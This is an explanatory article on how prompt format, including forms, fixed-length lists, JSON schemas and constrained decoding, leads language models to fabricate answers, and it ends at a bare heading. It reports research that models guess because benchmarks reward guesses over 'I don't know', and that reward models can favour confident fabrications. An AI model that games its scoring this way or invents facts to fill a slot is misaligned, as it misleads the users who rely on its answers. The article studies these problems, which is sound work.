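# How prompt format shapes the content of language model answers

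## What a prompt asks for besides information

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It usually contains a question or task and indicates what the answer should look like, such as a date, a list of five references, a filled-in form or a single word. Prompt format is everything in a prompt that sets the layout of the question or the shape of the answer, as distinct from the facts the prompt supplies. Format affects the content of answers as well as their appearance. A model that has no facts to put into the requested shape will often invent plausible ones instead of saying so.

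In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond with just the day and month if it knew. On three attempts it returned "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Three tries at one wording can't show that the format caused these errors, even though a date was the only kind of reply the prompt described. The researchers also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation without specifying a format, and none got the title or the year right. Since models also invent things in free prose, the question is how much the requested format adds to the problem.

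### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:". "Charles" should be very likely to come next, and once it is added, "Darwin" should be the most likely next token.

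The "A:" at the end of that prompt makes an answer the likely continuation, rather than, say, a second question, though it contains no information about Darwin. Another of the textbook's examples is stricter. The prompt gives a review, offers the choices "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative", and ends with "I believe the best answer is: (". The open bracket strongly suggests that the next token will be P or N, and the review should determine which is likelier.

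Jurafsky and Martin suggest that demonstrations, the worked examples people often paste into a prompt, also help mainly by showing the model the task and the output format. Demonstrations with wrong answers can still improve performance, which suggests that the model doesn't use them mainly as a source of facts.

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Knowing about Virginia Woolf, for example, helps it predict the end of "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". Developers then train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, a stage known as instruction tuning, which teaches it to carry out a request instead of continuing the text. They may also train it to say when it has no answer. Usman (2026) notes in *PhantomFill* that models often do say so, and that this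 behavior is trained. A chat model has therefore practiced both fulfilling requests and admitting ignorance, and problems arise when a request leaves no obvious place for the admission.

### Slots, schemas and ways out

A slot is a place in the answer that the prompt implies the model should fill, such as a date, a form field or a reference. Almost any text can fill the slot created by "Tell me about X", but other slots allow only a number or one word from a list of three.

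Fabrication is specific content, presented as fact, that neither the input nor anything the model learned supports. The more familiar word, "hallucination", has more than one meaning. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, and they note that it is also commonly used for text without grounding in the training data or the prompt. Fabrication is closer to the second meaning. A model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, and even then the date is fabricated. A model that repeats an error it learned from a bad website has said something false without fabricating it.

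Filler can also be text copied from the source. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, use the term "forced slots" for places in a list that no true item can fill. In an example they chose for clarity rather than at random, an email contains one request, but the prompt's format calls for at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the real request, then a sentence from the email that isn't a request, then the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". The last two entries are false as answers, even though every word of them comes from the email.

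Abstention means saying that the answer is unknown or that the evidence doesn't allow one, though researchers differ on exactly what it includes. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as refusing to answer and treats it as a spectrum that includes refusals on grounds of harm and partial abstention, where a model says it can't answer but then suggests an answer anyway. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, also counts replies that point out a problem in the question. Refusals on grounds of harm have little to do with missing facts. Partial abstention and objections to the question matter a good deal here, because they need space that some answer formats don't provide.

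The strictest formats come from software. A program that passes a model's answer to a database needs it in fixed fields, usually in a text format known as JSON. The developer lists those fields, and the values each may take, in a machine-readable schema. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft specification, describes a schema as a set of rules that determines which JSON documents fit. Under the draft, the check may depend only on the schema and the document, so an invented birth date in the right format passes just as a true one does.

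A required field is a schema field that the answer may not leave out. Developers don't always decide field by field which ones to require. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide tells them to mark every field as required and says the model will return a value for each. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide says required fields will be present because of constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the schema. When Anthropic's Java library builds a schema from a developer's code, it marks every field as required, even if the developer has used a setting to make one optional. Many fields are presumably required because of such defaults, without anyone having decided that every document will contain the fact.

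A required field must appear in the output, but the developer can still add an escape option, a permitted value such as null or "insufficient evidence" that the model can use when it has no answer. Null is JSON's standard way to represent no value, and OpenAI recommends it for imitating an optional field.

### An invented scholar, asked about in four ways

The following example, including the scholar Odalind Verhask, is made up. The table contains only prompts.

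| Prompt | Slots it opens | Where "I don't know" would fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is the scholar Odalind Verhask?" | One loose slot, for a description of any length | Anywhere; "I don't know of a scholar by that name" is a complete reply |
| "Fill in this form for the scholar Odalind Verhask. Born / Field / Best-known book" | Three: a date or place, a discipline, a title | In each blank, as "unknown", though the form doesn't mention that possibility |
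| "List the scholar Odalind Verhask's three main papers." | Three, each with room inside it for a title, a year and a journal | In place of the whole list |
| "Did the scholar Odalind Verhask teach in Vienna? Answer yes or no." | One, with two permitted values | Nowhere, unless the model disregards the instruction |

All four prompts rest on a false premise because they take for granted that the scholar exists. The request for papers also assumes that she wrote at least three. The best reply in every case is to challenge the premise, which is easy with the open question because an objection can be written as prose like any other answer. In the form, the model has to enter "unknown" three times or abandon the form. The list of papers sets a target of three, so a single honest entry such as "1. No papers found" looks like a mistake.

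Answering "no" to the yes-or-no question is strictly true, since Verhask never lived and so never taught in Vienna. Most readers would nonetheless take it as a fact about a real person's career. The answer also gives them very little to check, because an invented "no" looks the same as an informed one, whereas a suspicious reader can search for the title of an invented paper.

Suppose a developer now turns the form into a schema with three required fields. "Born" must be a date, "Field" must be "history", "law" or "economics", and "Best-known book" can be any text. A model can write "no record of this person" in the book field but not in the other two, so if it keeps to the schema, it has to supply a date and a discipline. In Usman's experiments with required fields, one model similarly invented values for closed lists and wrote disclaimers in free-text fields. Allowing null in all three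 fields would give the model an honest way to complete the form, though it may not use it.

### Recall and document retrieval

People use "retrieval" for two different ways of getting a fact into an answer. In recall, the model produces a fact it learned in training about the particular subject of the question, as when a chatbot without web access names the author of *The Origin of Species*. In document retrieval, a system fetches texts from the web or a company's files and places them in the prompt, so the model can find the fact there without having learned it beforehand.

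A model can't recall Verhask's birth date from training, and a search would find no page about her. The model can still give a date, because it has learned what scholars' birth dates generally look like. An answer based on that general pattern can look just like a recalled one, and can even be right. For example, a model that gives "history" as the field of an obscure real historian may have recalled the fact, or may only have picked a common discipline.

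Document retrieval helps when the documents contain the answer, but it doesn't determine what a model does when they cover only part of the question. The pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave two models reference material that answered only some parts of a question. Without instructions on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts (140 of 196), and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90% (161 of 178). Adding one sentence telling them to stay within the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%, but Llama, the smaller model, then also withheld answers on 7% of the parts the material did cover. A pilot with two small models is limited grounds for generalizing, but the size of the drop suggests that much gap-filling is a default and that the models could have held back.

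### Accuracy and fabrication are separate effects

Format can change how well a model answers questions it has the means to answer, such as when Charles Darwin was born. An accuracy effect is a difference in the share of right answers when thousands of such questions are asked both in a plain sentence and inside a schema. There is no right date to give for Verhask, so format can only change whether the model abstains or invents one, which is the fabrication effect.

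Kalai's birthday falls in between. The date exists, and a model given the right document could report it, but DeepSeek-V3 evidently had not learned it. So whether a question is answerable depends on what the model has learned and what the prompt supplies, as well as on whether an answer exists. This makes the two effects easy to confuse. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so an invented birthday and an "I don't know" get the same score. A drop in that score could mean that the model invented more answers or that it abstained more often.

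The same feature of a prompt may also push the two effects in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin report that prompts that spell out the possible answers lead to better performance. Asking a model to choose between "positive" and "negative" helps when the review is one or the other, but if somebody forgot to paste in the review, those choices leave the model no way to say that it is missing.

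Most of the older research concerns accuracy. Barali and Paudel's summary of it cites findings that JSON and similar formats lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats lower it more. Usman argues that such studies missed the larger problem because none of them measured how often models invent answers, and points to GPT-5.5, which fabricated in 2% of trials in prose and 100% with required fields. That is the largest contrast among thirteen models, and percentages from such different tasks are hard to compare. Still, the basic complaint is right, because a study that contains only answerable questions can't measure how often a model will invent an answer to an unanswerable one.

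Different kinds of study can establish different things. Mathematical theory can show that errors must follow from certain assumptions about training, as Kalai and colleagues argue for models fresh from pretraining, but it doesn't give an error rate for any particular chatbot. Layout experiments keep an answerable question fixed and change how it appears on the page, so they can show that format causes a change in accuracy. To study fabrication, researchers build inputs that lack the evidence needed for an answer, then vary the form of the answer requested. Usman's social media posts, for instance, include counts of likes and replies but no reply text, so any concrete account of what the replies contain must be fabricated. These experiments can also establish cause and effect, but the posts are synthetic, so a fabrication rate of 100% on them is not the rate in ordinary use.

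Knowledge tests compare subjects a model has learned about with subjects it hasn't, or remove the subject from the question, to find out how many right answers the model could reach by guessing. Measurements of the numbers a network computes while answering can show whether it processes familiar and unfamiliar names differently. If researchers alter those numbers and the answer changes, they have some evidence of what caused the answer. Observation of real use can show how often invented dates and references reach people, but it gives weak evidence about causes, because users choose their own wording and nobody sees what the model would have written in response to different wording.

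## Why training and decoding favour a filled slot

There are three theoretical reasons why a model might fill a slot it has no facts for. Text that looks like a form usually contains entries, the tests developers rely on reward guessing, and some software allows only replies that fill the slot. These reasons explain different parts of the behavior, but even together they don't explain why one model declines to answer when another makes something up.

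### Prediction settles the type of answer before its value

In ordinary text, a date nearly always follows "Born:". A model can learn this from encyclopedia entries and author biographies about other people, so it can predict that a date comes next without any information about the person in question. Writers of such text also lack information more often than they say so, presumably because a writer who doesn't know a birth date tends to leave out the line instead of writing "Born: unknown".

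A model can also get the value from general patterns. Take the invented scholar Odalind Verhask again, and suppose the model has learned roughly when scholars were born and how first names go in and out of fashion. The numbers below are made up.

| Period of birth | Share of scholars in general | Scholars of that period with a name like "Odalind" | Share once the name is taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
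| 1800–1899 | 0.20 | 6 in 1,000 | 0.46 |
| 1900–1949 | 0.30 | 3 in 1,000 | 0.35 |
| 1950–1999 | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.19 |

Each value in the last column is the product of the two values before it, divided by the sum of all those products. This is Bayes' rule for combining a prior expectation with evidence. The old-fashioned name shifts the most likely period from the late twentieth century to the nineteenth. A date from the 1870s would therefore be based entirely on statistics about other people. Researchers can look for such general expectations in real models by removing the subject from the question, which gives a prompt-only distribution.

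Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.97 to some date and 0.03 to the word "unknown". Each century has more than 36,000 days, so "unknown" is over a thousand times as likely as any single date. The model will still usually write a date, because it produces one token at a time. If the first token covers the first two digits of the year, "19" gets a probability of 0.52, "18" gets 0.45 and "unknown" gets 0.03. Even software that always picks the most likely token would start with "19", and then only the rest of a year would make sense. The finished date becomes part of the text, so the model fills the next slot for a person whose birth date appears to be recorded. That should make "unknown" less likely there as well.

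*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that models predict text partly by inferring what sort of writer would have produced it. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) similarly describes a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, a half-completed reference form implies a writer who knows the facts, so a date continues the document better than an admission of ignorance. Whether the model fabricates an answer depends on which kind of writer the prompt and the training suggest, since a careful archivist filling in the same form would write "not recorded" where necessary.

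Some evidence suggests that the wording around a question strongly affects the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, combined 12 prompt templates with 500 examples from each of five datasets and ran them on small open models of up to four billion parameters. The templates typically had more influence than the questions on the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. Liu and Chu also derive a limit on how far two prompts with the same meaning can differ in the probability they give a token. The limit is approximately the distance between the model's internal representations of the two prompts, multiplied by how sensitive the output is to changes in those representations. In Llama3.2-3B, that distance grew from close to 0 to about 70 across the layers, which makes the limit too loose to guarantee similar outputs. A loose limit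 does not show that the outputs will differ, so the better evidence is a follow-up experiment in which prompt sensitivity fell when they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer. None of this measures fabrication, because most of the questions were multiple-choice with a correct option.

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language as a whole. They caution against blaming next-word prediction, even though a model may have no valid way to complete an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on". Statistically, they argue, the fact that a model produces one word at a time matters no more than the fact that people speak that way. Their argument concerns why models make errors at all, so some openings could still produce more errors than others.

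### Why rarely seen facts lead to errors

To estimate how often a model will be wrong, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with judging them. Imagine a classifier that has to label statements as valid or invalid, where half come from error-free training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this job if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of mistakes as a classifier:

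error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's mistake rate) − (valid replies ÷ possible errors) − δ

A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the second term is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. If a birthday never appeared in training, no pattern distinguishes the right date from the wrong ones, so the classifier makes many mistakes, and so does the model when it writes.

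Facts that appear exactly once in training help estimate how many never appeared. In Alan Turing's method, the share of observations seen only once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, though not necessarily the ones it saw once. The full theorem subtracts a further term from this lower bound, which shrinks as the training data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model and a once-seen share of 20%, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% with a billion training examples, but only about 8% with a million.

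A model could avoid all these errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then be a poor predictor of text. The theorem allows the rate at which people decline to answer in the training text to vary by question, and a well-fitted model should roughly reproduce those rates. If people decline less often in forms than in conversations, the model should too.

For simplicity, Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact can be written in only one way, as in the birthday prompt, and they expect more errors when there are several ways to state it. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a strict format causes more fabrication than a loose one, and they don't draw that conclusion.

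An earlier version of the theory (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) did not include prompts, so it couldn't address format. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version also didn't define truth separately from the training text. By its definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated if and only if it produced statements absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version adds prompts and "I don't know" answers and distinguishes valid statements from errors, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors.

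The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program makes no errors but is badly calibrated in their sense. Developers can likewise train a model away from the distribution of its training text, so it matters what they reward when they do.

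### Most tests reward a guess

DeepSeek-V3 answered the birthday prompt with a date every time, even though the prompt included the words "If you know", so a condition may have little effect on its own. The format also left no place for partial knowledge. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct, but a model that knew only the season and had to name a day would be right about once in 91 tries.

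In a prompt with almost the same format, Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told the model to give only the number, with no commentary, if it knew. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials; the right answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, counts letters reliably. Unlike in the previous example, the prompt contained everything needed to answer correctly, so V3's error was a failure of accuracy rather than a fabrication.

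Guessing persists through later training, Kalai and colleagues argue, because of how researchers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give a point only for a correct answer. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and an abstention scores none, so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. On a test asking for the birthdays of 365 people, a model that has never seen those dates and picks at random can expect about one point. A model that always answers "I don't know" gets zero and ranks lower, even though the guessing model stated about 364 false dates.

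Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, though its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Five of the ten use multiple-choice questions at least in part, which give models a closed list of answers and reward them for always picking one. Another, IFEval, uses a program to check whether a response followed its instructions. Developers who train models to do well on such tests may be teaching them to fill every slot, though the benchmarks alone don't prove this.

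The proposed remedy is to penalize errors. An evaluator chooses a confidence threshold t, gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which equals (p − t)/(1 − t). That is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% likely to be right can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it can expect to lose 0.6 points. A random birthday now costs nearly 3 points on average.

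This works only if the model's confidence is realistic. GPT-4's developers found that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. A model that is 90% confident but right only 50% of the time would answer under the 75% rule and lose 1 point per question on average.

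Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold and the penalty in each question, so that a single model can adjust to any threshold. Their suggested wording combines this scoring rule with permission to reply "I don't know". If a model abstained more after reading it, the cause might be the penalty, or it might be the permission and the ready-made phrase. A fair test would have to include a prompt that gives the permission without the penalty. With document retrieval, ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer.

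Changing the reward during training gives more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced incorrect answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that incentives can change how often a model abstains, but it doesn't establish that existing chatbots guess because of benchmark scoring, since developers reward other things too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points to the reward model, a second model that developers often use to score answers during training. If it gives higher scores to long, confident replies, it will push the model being trained toward detailed fabrications, even if no benchmark is involved.

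### Constrained decoding removes the refusal

Prediction and incentives make a model more likely to fill a slot, but software can force it to. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how this works through constrained decoding. The software converts the developer's schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. After each token, it determines which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the schema has one field called "value" that must hold a number, the model can write a number there but not a word such as "unknown".

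OpenAI used constrained decoding because training alone did not always produce output that matched the schema. On the company's benchmark, a version of GPT-4o trained to understand complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time, and constrained decoding raised that to 100%. Both training and constrained decoding push the model to complete the schema, but OpenAI acknowledges that the values it fills in can still be wrong.

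When the software blocks some tokens, it rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. Suppose Verhask's "Field" must be history, law or economics. Without this constraint, the model would decline with probability 0.90 and choose the three labels with probabilities 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The software blocks the refusal and divides the three remaining probabilities by their total, 0.10, which raises history to 0.50, law to 0.30 and economics to 0.20.

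The order of the labels and the ratios between them haven't changed, but the strong preference for declining has disappeared. A model with no inclination to decline and a real 50% confidence in history would produce exactly the same distribution, so anyone who sees only the finished field can't tell which kind of model produced it. More accurate odds among the labels wouldn't help, because the missing information is about whether to choose a label at all.

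If the developer adds null as an escape option, the 0.90 probability of a prose refusal doesn't automatically move to it. A prose refusal might begin with "I", whereas null is a different token with its own probability. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the labels have probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 before the software blocks anything, and the rest is split between null and prose refusals. The model gives null only 0.01 when the schema permits it but nothing draws attention to it, and 0.60 when the prompt explains when to use it.

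| Output | Refusal banned | Null permitted but not explained | Null permitted and explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | Not available | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| History | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Law | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Economics | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Permitting null reduces the chance of an invented label from 100% to 91% without an explanation, and to 14% with one. The size of the effect depends on the model and the wording, but the arithmetic shows why permitting null does not guarantee that a model won't invent a label. One OpenAI example permits null for a task's due date and adds a description saying that the date can be null if not specified.

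These calculations treat each label as a single token. With longer replies, blocking tokens one at a time can turn an abstention into an answer. Suppose the question is whether Verhask taught in Vienna and the schema allows only "Yes" or "No". Without constraints, the model would write "No record of such a scholar" with probability 0.60, "I don't know" with 0.30, "Yes" with 0.06 and "No" with 0.04. The first token is therefore "No" with probability 0.64, almost all of it from "No record of such a scholar". The software blocks "I", which raises "No" to 0.91 after rescaling, and then blocks any continuation. The output is usually "No", although the model gave "Yes" a slightly higher probability than "No" as a complete reply.

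OpenAI's guide to the feature warns that a model will always try to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it. The guide advises developers to tell the model in the prompt to return empty values or a specific sentence for such inputs. Safety refusals don't have to follow the schema, and the software reports them in a separate field. This means an exception to the schema is technically possible, and developers can build a similar one for missing facts.

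Constrained output can fail in other ways besides invented values. In *OpenAI structured outputs*, Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who explains that failures become rarer but more catastrophic when software enforces a format. A model that gets too confused can get stuck in a loop, printing output that is technically valid. An endless loop is easier to notice than an invented date in the right format.

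### Why the same format produces different answers

Scoring incentives explain why models guess in general better than they explain why format affects guessing. If training simply rewarded guessing, a model should guess in prose as well as in a form. Yet in Usman's experiments GPT-5.5 rarely fabricated in prose and always did with required fields. Perhaps models learn to guess mainly where the prompt resembles a test, with short answers and closed lists, and learn to admit ignorance in conversation. That would make the incentive explanation consistent with Usman's results, but the scoring arithmetic is the same for every format, so it doesn't predict this difference.

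Constrained decoding explains the contrast more easily when a schema allows no honest entry. It can't be the whole explanation, because models also fill slots when they can write anything. DeepSeek-V3 gave its invented birthdays in an ordinary chat app, where it could have replied with a sentence instead.

The theory also counts errors too coarsely to compare formats well. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it sorts replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", without distinguishing small errors from large ones. A form with three invented entries would count as one error, the same as a form with only one. Hedged or deliberately vague replies don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

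None of the three mechanisms predicts how much probability a particular model will put on abstaining, which decides the outcome wherever the format permits an abstention. A model that fills the slot may have failed to register that the subject is unfamiliar, or it may have registered this and completed the form anyway because its training favored following the requested format. These possibilities call for different remedies. A model of the first kind should fabricate in prose too, whereas a model of the second kind should abstain once the form is gone. GPT-5.5's low fabrication rate in prose fits the second explanation, at least for the material in Usman's tests. Refusal alone doesn't show whether a model that declines under the same format is better than GPT-5.5 at recognizing missing facts or just more willing to leave a form incomplete.

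## Experiments that change only the layout of an answerable question

Layout experiments measure how a prompt's layout affects accuracy on questions that models can often answer. They provide only indirect evidence about fabrication, but they show how much a model's output can depend on parts of the prompt that carry no information.

### Colons, spaces and capitals

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that generates versions of a prompt that differ only in appearance. It treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a place for the text. The program can change the separator, put the label in capitals, alter the spacing between fields, or number a list of options with Roman numerals instead of letters. It never replaces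 a label with a synonym, because that might change the meaning. Each prompt also contained an instruction and worked examples, and the researchers used the same examples in the same order across versions.

Running every format on every question would take too much compute, so FormatSpread tests formats on small batches of questions and uses most of its evaluation budget on those that seem to have the highest or lowest accuracy. It uses half the budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the two.

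Across 53 tasks, each tested with ten random formats, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The most quoted result is the largest, a spread of 76 points on one task with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. The median is a better guide to the typical spread, though it is probably too low, because trying more formats can widen the gap but not narrow it. Spreads remained substantial with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning.

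How well a format worked for one model was also only weakly correlated with how well it worked for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the order would reverse, again by at least two points, in a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. A comparison that uses a single format could therefore be statistically significant and still reverse after a change in punctuation.

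### Markdown, JSON and newer models

Developers choose between whole layout styles more often than between a colon and a dash. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared the same prompts written in plain text, in Markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists), and in the data formats YAML and JSON. The layout of the whole prompt changed, including the instructions and examples, so "JSON" here refers to the format of the prompt. The table gives the best and worst format for some of the study's tests, with scores in percent.

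| Test | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-4 preview (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | JSON 59.7, Markdown 50.0 | Markdown 81.3, JSON 77.8 | Markdown 81.2, JSON 73.9 |
| HumanEval, writing code | JSON 59.8, plain text 40.2 | Plain text 76.2, JSON 22.0 | Markdown 86.6, plain text 82.9 |
| HumanEval-X, translating code | YAML 69.8, plain text 63.0 | JSON 72.3, plain text 65.0 | JSON 72.4, plain text 63.9 |

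JSON was the best format for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and the worst for both versions of GPT-4. He et al. conclude that larger models are more robust, which fits the November version of GPT-4 fairly well. But the June version scored 54 points lower on HumanEval with JSON, the largest drop in the study. JSON was also that model's best format for translating code, so I doubt that it made the model so much worse at programming. Malformed output on that one test seems a likelier cause.

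They also report that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to Markdown and JSON versions of the prompt on only 16% of MMLU questions. Two random guesses among four options would agree 25% of the time, so the comparison probably counted replies as different when they chose the same option but worded it differently. The 16% is therefore probably not the share of questions on which the model kept its answer.

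*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of small format changes as FormatSpread on 52 tasks and eight open models with up to nine billion parameters. It also tested two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On individual tasks, the spread for the two larger models still reached 8 to 10 points. Asking each question in several formats and taking the most common answer cut these two models' average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points.

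The study mainly compared ways of making models less sensitive to format. The most successful, Batch Calibration, measures how strongly a model favors each label on average over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from its scores. This raised accuracy in all eight open models and significantly reduced the spread in six. This suggests that a layout pushes a model toward certain labels whatever the question, much as the prompt-only distribution favors certain answers when the subject is missing. The correction worked less well when 90% of the right answers belonged to one class, because the average then reflected the true distribution of answers as well as the bias.

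However, a general push toward certain labels can't be the whole explanation. In his master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that the specific pairing of template and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples. His templates varied wording more than layout, but the result fits Sclar and colleagues' finding that formats may not be good or bad in themselves. A template that helps with one question can hurt with another, and an average over thousands of questions hides much of this.

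### How much of the spread comes from scoring

Many of these scores come from a program that searches the model's output for an answer in a set form, such as a single letter. If the model writes a sentence instead, the program may count a correct answer as wrong. The main objection to this research is that some of the apparent loss of accuracy is only a failure to produce text the program can read.

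*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on seven question-answering tasks with five "wrappers", or sets of formatting instructions around the same question. The wrappers asked for the answer alone, a JSON object, labeled lines, labeled lines between begin and end markers, or reasoning followed by an answer. Each model answered 200 questions per task five times in every wrapper, for 140,000 answers in total. Mehta measured the gap between the best and worst wrapper in accuracy (the Format Sensitivity Index) and in the share of answers a program could read.

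| Model | Gap in accuracy, in points | Gap in readable answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The models with the biggest gaps in accuracy also had the biggest gaps in how many of their answers the program could read. Phi-4's results with the JSON wrapper show why. Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with the punctuation that marks a Markdown code block, although the instructions said not to use Markdown. The program could read only 2.8% of the answers, and Phi-4 scored 0.7%. Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so we can learn almost nothing about what the model knows from a score that low.

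Across all combinations of model, task and wrapper, a 10-point drop in readability went with a drop in accuracy of about 8 points, after Mehta controlled for each of those factors. Part of this relationship is true by definition. Since unreadable answers score zero,

accuracy = share of answers that are readable × share of readable answers that are right.

If a model got 82% of its readable answers right in every wrapper, a 10-point drop in the share of readable answers would lower its score by 8.2 points, even if the wrapper had no effect on which answers it chose. Mehta's result is close to that, so readability seems to explain most of the differences in this experiment.

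The experiment may also exaggerate how often answers are unreadable in practice, because it cut off every reply after 24 tokens, leaving little room for reasoning before an answer. Qwen-2.5-72B's output was almost always readable, and the highest and lowest of its five accuracy scores differed by only 2.4 points. Some of that gap may be noise, since chance alone can make the scores differ.

This objection doesn't apply to most of Sclar and colleagues' results, which came from probability ranking. In this method, the researcher looks up the probability the model gives to each permitted answer and takes the most probable one. The model's written reply isn't used, so an answer can't fail for lack of the right punctuation. The 7.5-point median comes from this method, and spreads were even larger when the researchers checked generated text.

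Seleznyov and colleagues compared the two methods in eight open models. In every model, scores varied more across formats with generated text than with probability ranking, but the size of the gap differed widely. For Gemma 2 9B, two standard deviations across formats came to 32 points with generated text and 3 with probability ranking. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 11 and 9. Most of Gemma's sensitivity to format therefore disappears when its output doesn't have to be parsed, while most of the small Llama model's remains. Scoring accounts for a large part of the spread in some models. If a study doesn't report how many answers it could parse, readers can't tell how much of its spread comes from scoring.

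### Does answering in JSON harm reasoning?

A format could also reduce accuracy by leaving the model no room to work out the answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) argues that format restrictions such as JSON weaken reasoning, and that stricter ones generally weaken it more. One possible reason is the order of the fields. If the "answer" field comes before the "reasoning" field, the model has to answer before it has written any reasoning.

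The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied that the study's prompts for structured and unstructured answers were not equally good. It reported that structured answers did at least as well once the prompts were better matched. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but its criticism is reasonable. If only one prompt asks a model to work step by step, the comparison measures the effect of that request as well as the effect of the format.

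The other experiments don't settle this dispute. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the JSON was in the prompt. Mehta did ask for JSON answers, but his format allowed only one key, for the answer, and his software didn't enforce the format. A fair test would use the same instructions and examples for both kinds of output and give the model the same space to reason before it answers. It would also separate asking for JSON from enforcing it, since constrained decoding makes every answer readable but can't supply missing reasoning. A developer can avoid the most obvious problem by putting a reasoning field before the answer field.

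### One item as four kinds of question

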